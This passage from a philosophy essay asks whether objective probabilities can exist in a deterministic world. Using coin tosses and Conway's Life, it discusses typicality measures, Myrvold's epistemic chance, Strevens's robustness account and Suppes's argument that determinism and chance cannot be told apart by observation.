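We can count the possible states of a finite Life board. A board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, and fewer than one in 10⁸⁸ of them have a share of live cells outside the range from 49 to 51 per cent. Boards that start about half full therefore outnumber the others so heavily that we don't need a precise probability for them, only a sense in which the others are few.

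A continuous world has infinitely many starting states, so "nearly all" requires a measure, and critics suspect that this measure is really a probability. Supporters reply that it needs to specify much less than a probability distribution does. According to *Reviving Frequentism*, a probability distribution contains much more information than we need to obtain the probabilities of frequencies. The same sets of tosses are overwhelmingly large under very different measures, and only very peculiar measures, which the philosopher Jacob Rosenthal calls "eccentric", lead to other results.

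In classical mechanics, supporters can also appeal to the standard measure of volume in the space of possible states, because the motion preserves it. States that fill a certain volume now will fill the same volume tomorrow, so it doesn't matter when the volume is measured. Life's rule doesn't preserve an equal weighting of boards. If all boards count equally at tick 0, nearly all of them are about half full, but one tick later nearly all of their successors are about 27 per cent full. Anyone who counts boards equally therefore has to choose a tick at which to do so, and the rule gives no reason to choose the first.

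Supporters of typicality also face the question of why we should expect the actual world to be typical, since it could have started in an untypical state. They may have to say that it is simply reasonable to expect what nearly all possibilities have in common. That sounds like a rule for credences, which brings their view close to the next one.

### Credence passed through the laws

In 2012 the philosopher Wayne Myrvold proposed that the probability of 1/2 comes from credence and physics together. Reasonable people have different credences about how fast a thumb will spin a coin, as if one expected Ann's spread and another Ben's. The laws turn each person's credences about the launch into credences about the landing, and for a vigorous toss these are all close to 1/2. Myrvold calls the result an epistemic chance. It is epistemic because it starts from what someone believes, but it resembles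 an objective chance because the dynamics remove nearly all of the disagreement.

The spread in this account is an opinion, so Myrvold doesn't have to find a probability in the first state of the universe, but he does have to say which opinions are reasonable. Somebody could be convinced, for no reason, that the spin will miss every tails band, and given the laws, they would then be certain of heads. We can exclude this person by requiring that, without evidence, nobody treat two almost identical launches very differently. This requirement is much weaker than Laplace's demand to treat all possibilities equally.

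*Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) notes that Chloé de Canson has nevertheless criticised the idea that probabilities obtained in this way could be objective enough. If there is no fact about which credences are reasonable, agreement among reasonable people won't establish a fact about the probability of heads. There is also a technical worry about what "almost identical" means, because, as Strevens points out, whether a device is microconstant depends on how we measure its starting conditions. A contrived enough scale for spin could stretch every heads band and shrink every tails band, and a distribution of spins that was smooth on that scale would favour heads. Defenders have to rule out such scales, perhaps on the grounds that physics uses ordinary quantities such as speed and time.

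In *A subjectivist's guide to deterministic chance*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses reasonable credences in a similar way, but he calls the results chances. He argues that they obey a version of Lewis's Principal Principle and can explain long-run frequencies. He also expects that people who say the only chances in such a world are 0 and 1 will accept much of what he says about coins once he rewords it. The dispute is therefore partly about who may use the word "chance", but not entirely, because a frequency can explain something about the world only if it reflects more than our opinions.

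### A spread made of actual tosses

On Strevens's account, a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads if its dynamics are microconstant with strike ratio 1/2 and the spin speeds in nearly every long series of actual tosses form a smooth spread. He treats that spread as a set of facts about how often people produced each speed, not as a probability. Because he needs no probability for any particular spin, he avoids the regress back to the beginning of the universe.

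This seems to bring back the problem of flukes, since the actual spins might have been smooth by accident. Strevens therefore adds that the smoothness must be robust, meaning that further tosses would very likely have had it too. Suppose someone idly playing with her hair had instead tossed a coin 500 times. Given what human muscles are like and how they vary, nearly every way of starting those tosses would have produced a smooth spread of speeds. The exact speeds would have been different, but that doesn't affect the ratio.

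Strevens argues that "very likely" and "nearly every" only compare sizes, such as the lengths of stretches of time, although they look like statements of probability. We are confident that 500 more tosses would have been smooth, he says, even though we have no idea whether there is any physical probability for how someone might have come to make them. So our confidence can't depend on a belief about that probability.

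He leaves one choice to the reader. We can keep the requirement that actual tosses were smooth, in which case a probability always gives information about what happened. Or we can drop it and rely on robustness alone, in which case a coin could have a probability of 1/2 even in a world where nearly all tosses landed heads by a fluke, or where people tossed coins only 20 times. It is natural to want probabilities to be informative in this way and also to exist in such worlds, but no account of probability in a determined world can satisfy both wishes.

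Strevens's answer applies only in part to the Life board. People toss coins many times, so there are many spins to compare, whereas the board has only one starting state. An inhabitant can compare different regions of that state, which on a large random board vary as different tosses do. But no earlier process gave the regions their statistics, so robustness cannot explain them. At that point we seem to be left with a summary of the starting board, as Loewer proposes, or with reasonable opinion about it, as Myrvold proposes.

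Two papers from September 2026 move away from the assumption that everything depends on whether the world is deterministic. *A unified interpretation of probability* defends objective probability values but holds that whether a system counts as deterministic depends on the knowledge of whoever assigns the probabilities. On such a view, a coin toss can be chancy for one person and settled for the engineer who programmed the flipping machine. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* questions Lewis's link between objective probability and indeterminism. Quantum mechanics has deterministic and indeterministic interpretations that no experiment can tell apart, so current physics doesn't require anyone to assume real chance. The paper adds that even if quantum mechanics does contain true probabilities, it is unclear whether they have any bearing on the ones we use every day.

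### Could anyone tell the difference?

Patrick Suppes argued in 1993 that we may be unable to tell by observation whether a process is deterministic or random. For example, in a simple cellular automaton, every cell in an endless row copies its right-hand neighbour at each tick. An observer who sees only one cell reads off the starting row, one cell per tick. If the starting row has the statistics of coin tosses, so do the readings, and no test on them could show that the cell's values weren't set by a coin toss at every tick.

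The ambiguity remains even with a better instrument. Someone who sees ten cells in a row can predict the leftmost one for the next nine ticks. But at each tick a new state enters from the right, and the observer can't predict it from the visible cells. The observations fit both a deterministic model with an unseen row of cells and a model with a coin at the right-hand edge.

Suppes relied on a theorem by the mathematician Donald Ornstein, which covers more realistic systems, such as a ball bouncing on a billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. For any measurements short of perfect precision, there is a random process that we couldn't distinguish from the ball's motion. Suppes concluded that experience can never refute either a belief in determinism or a belief in chance.

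John Winnie objected in 1997 that the two models are not on equal terms. Each time we improve the instrument, something that looked random turns out to be predictable. The ten-cell observer knows in advance what the one-cell observer will see for the next nine ticks. If every improvement has this effect, the deterministic model explains why, while the random model has to move its coin toss further out each time. Charlotte Werndl, another critic, pointed out that evidence for a model can also come from outside the system it describes. Newton's mechanics did well on planets and pendulums before anyone applied it to billiard balls, which is indirect evidence for the deterministic model of the ball. Suppes's supporters can correctly answer that we measured the planets and pendulums with limited precision too, but that doesn't make the two models of the billiard table equally well supported unless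 someone also has a random theory that does as well on everything else.

Unlike the billiard player, an inhabitant of Life can keep an exact record of what it sees, because each cell is either live or dead. It could therefore detect cells flipping at random. After a billion updates without an exception, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of random flips is below three in a billion. But this is evidence only about the cells it can see. Gliders still arrive without warning at the edge of its view, and a random source just beyond the edge could produce arrivals that look the same. A wider view would reveal that source, but the inhabitant could not rule out another one beyond the new edge.
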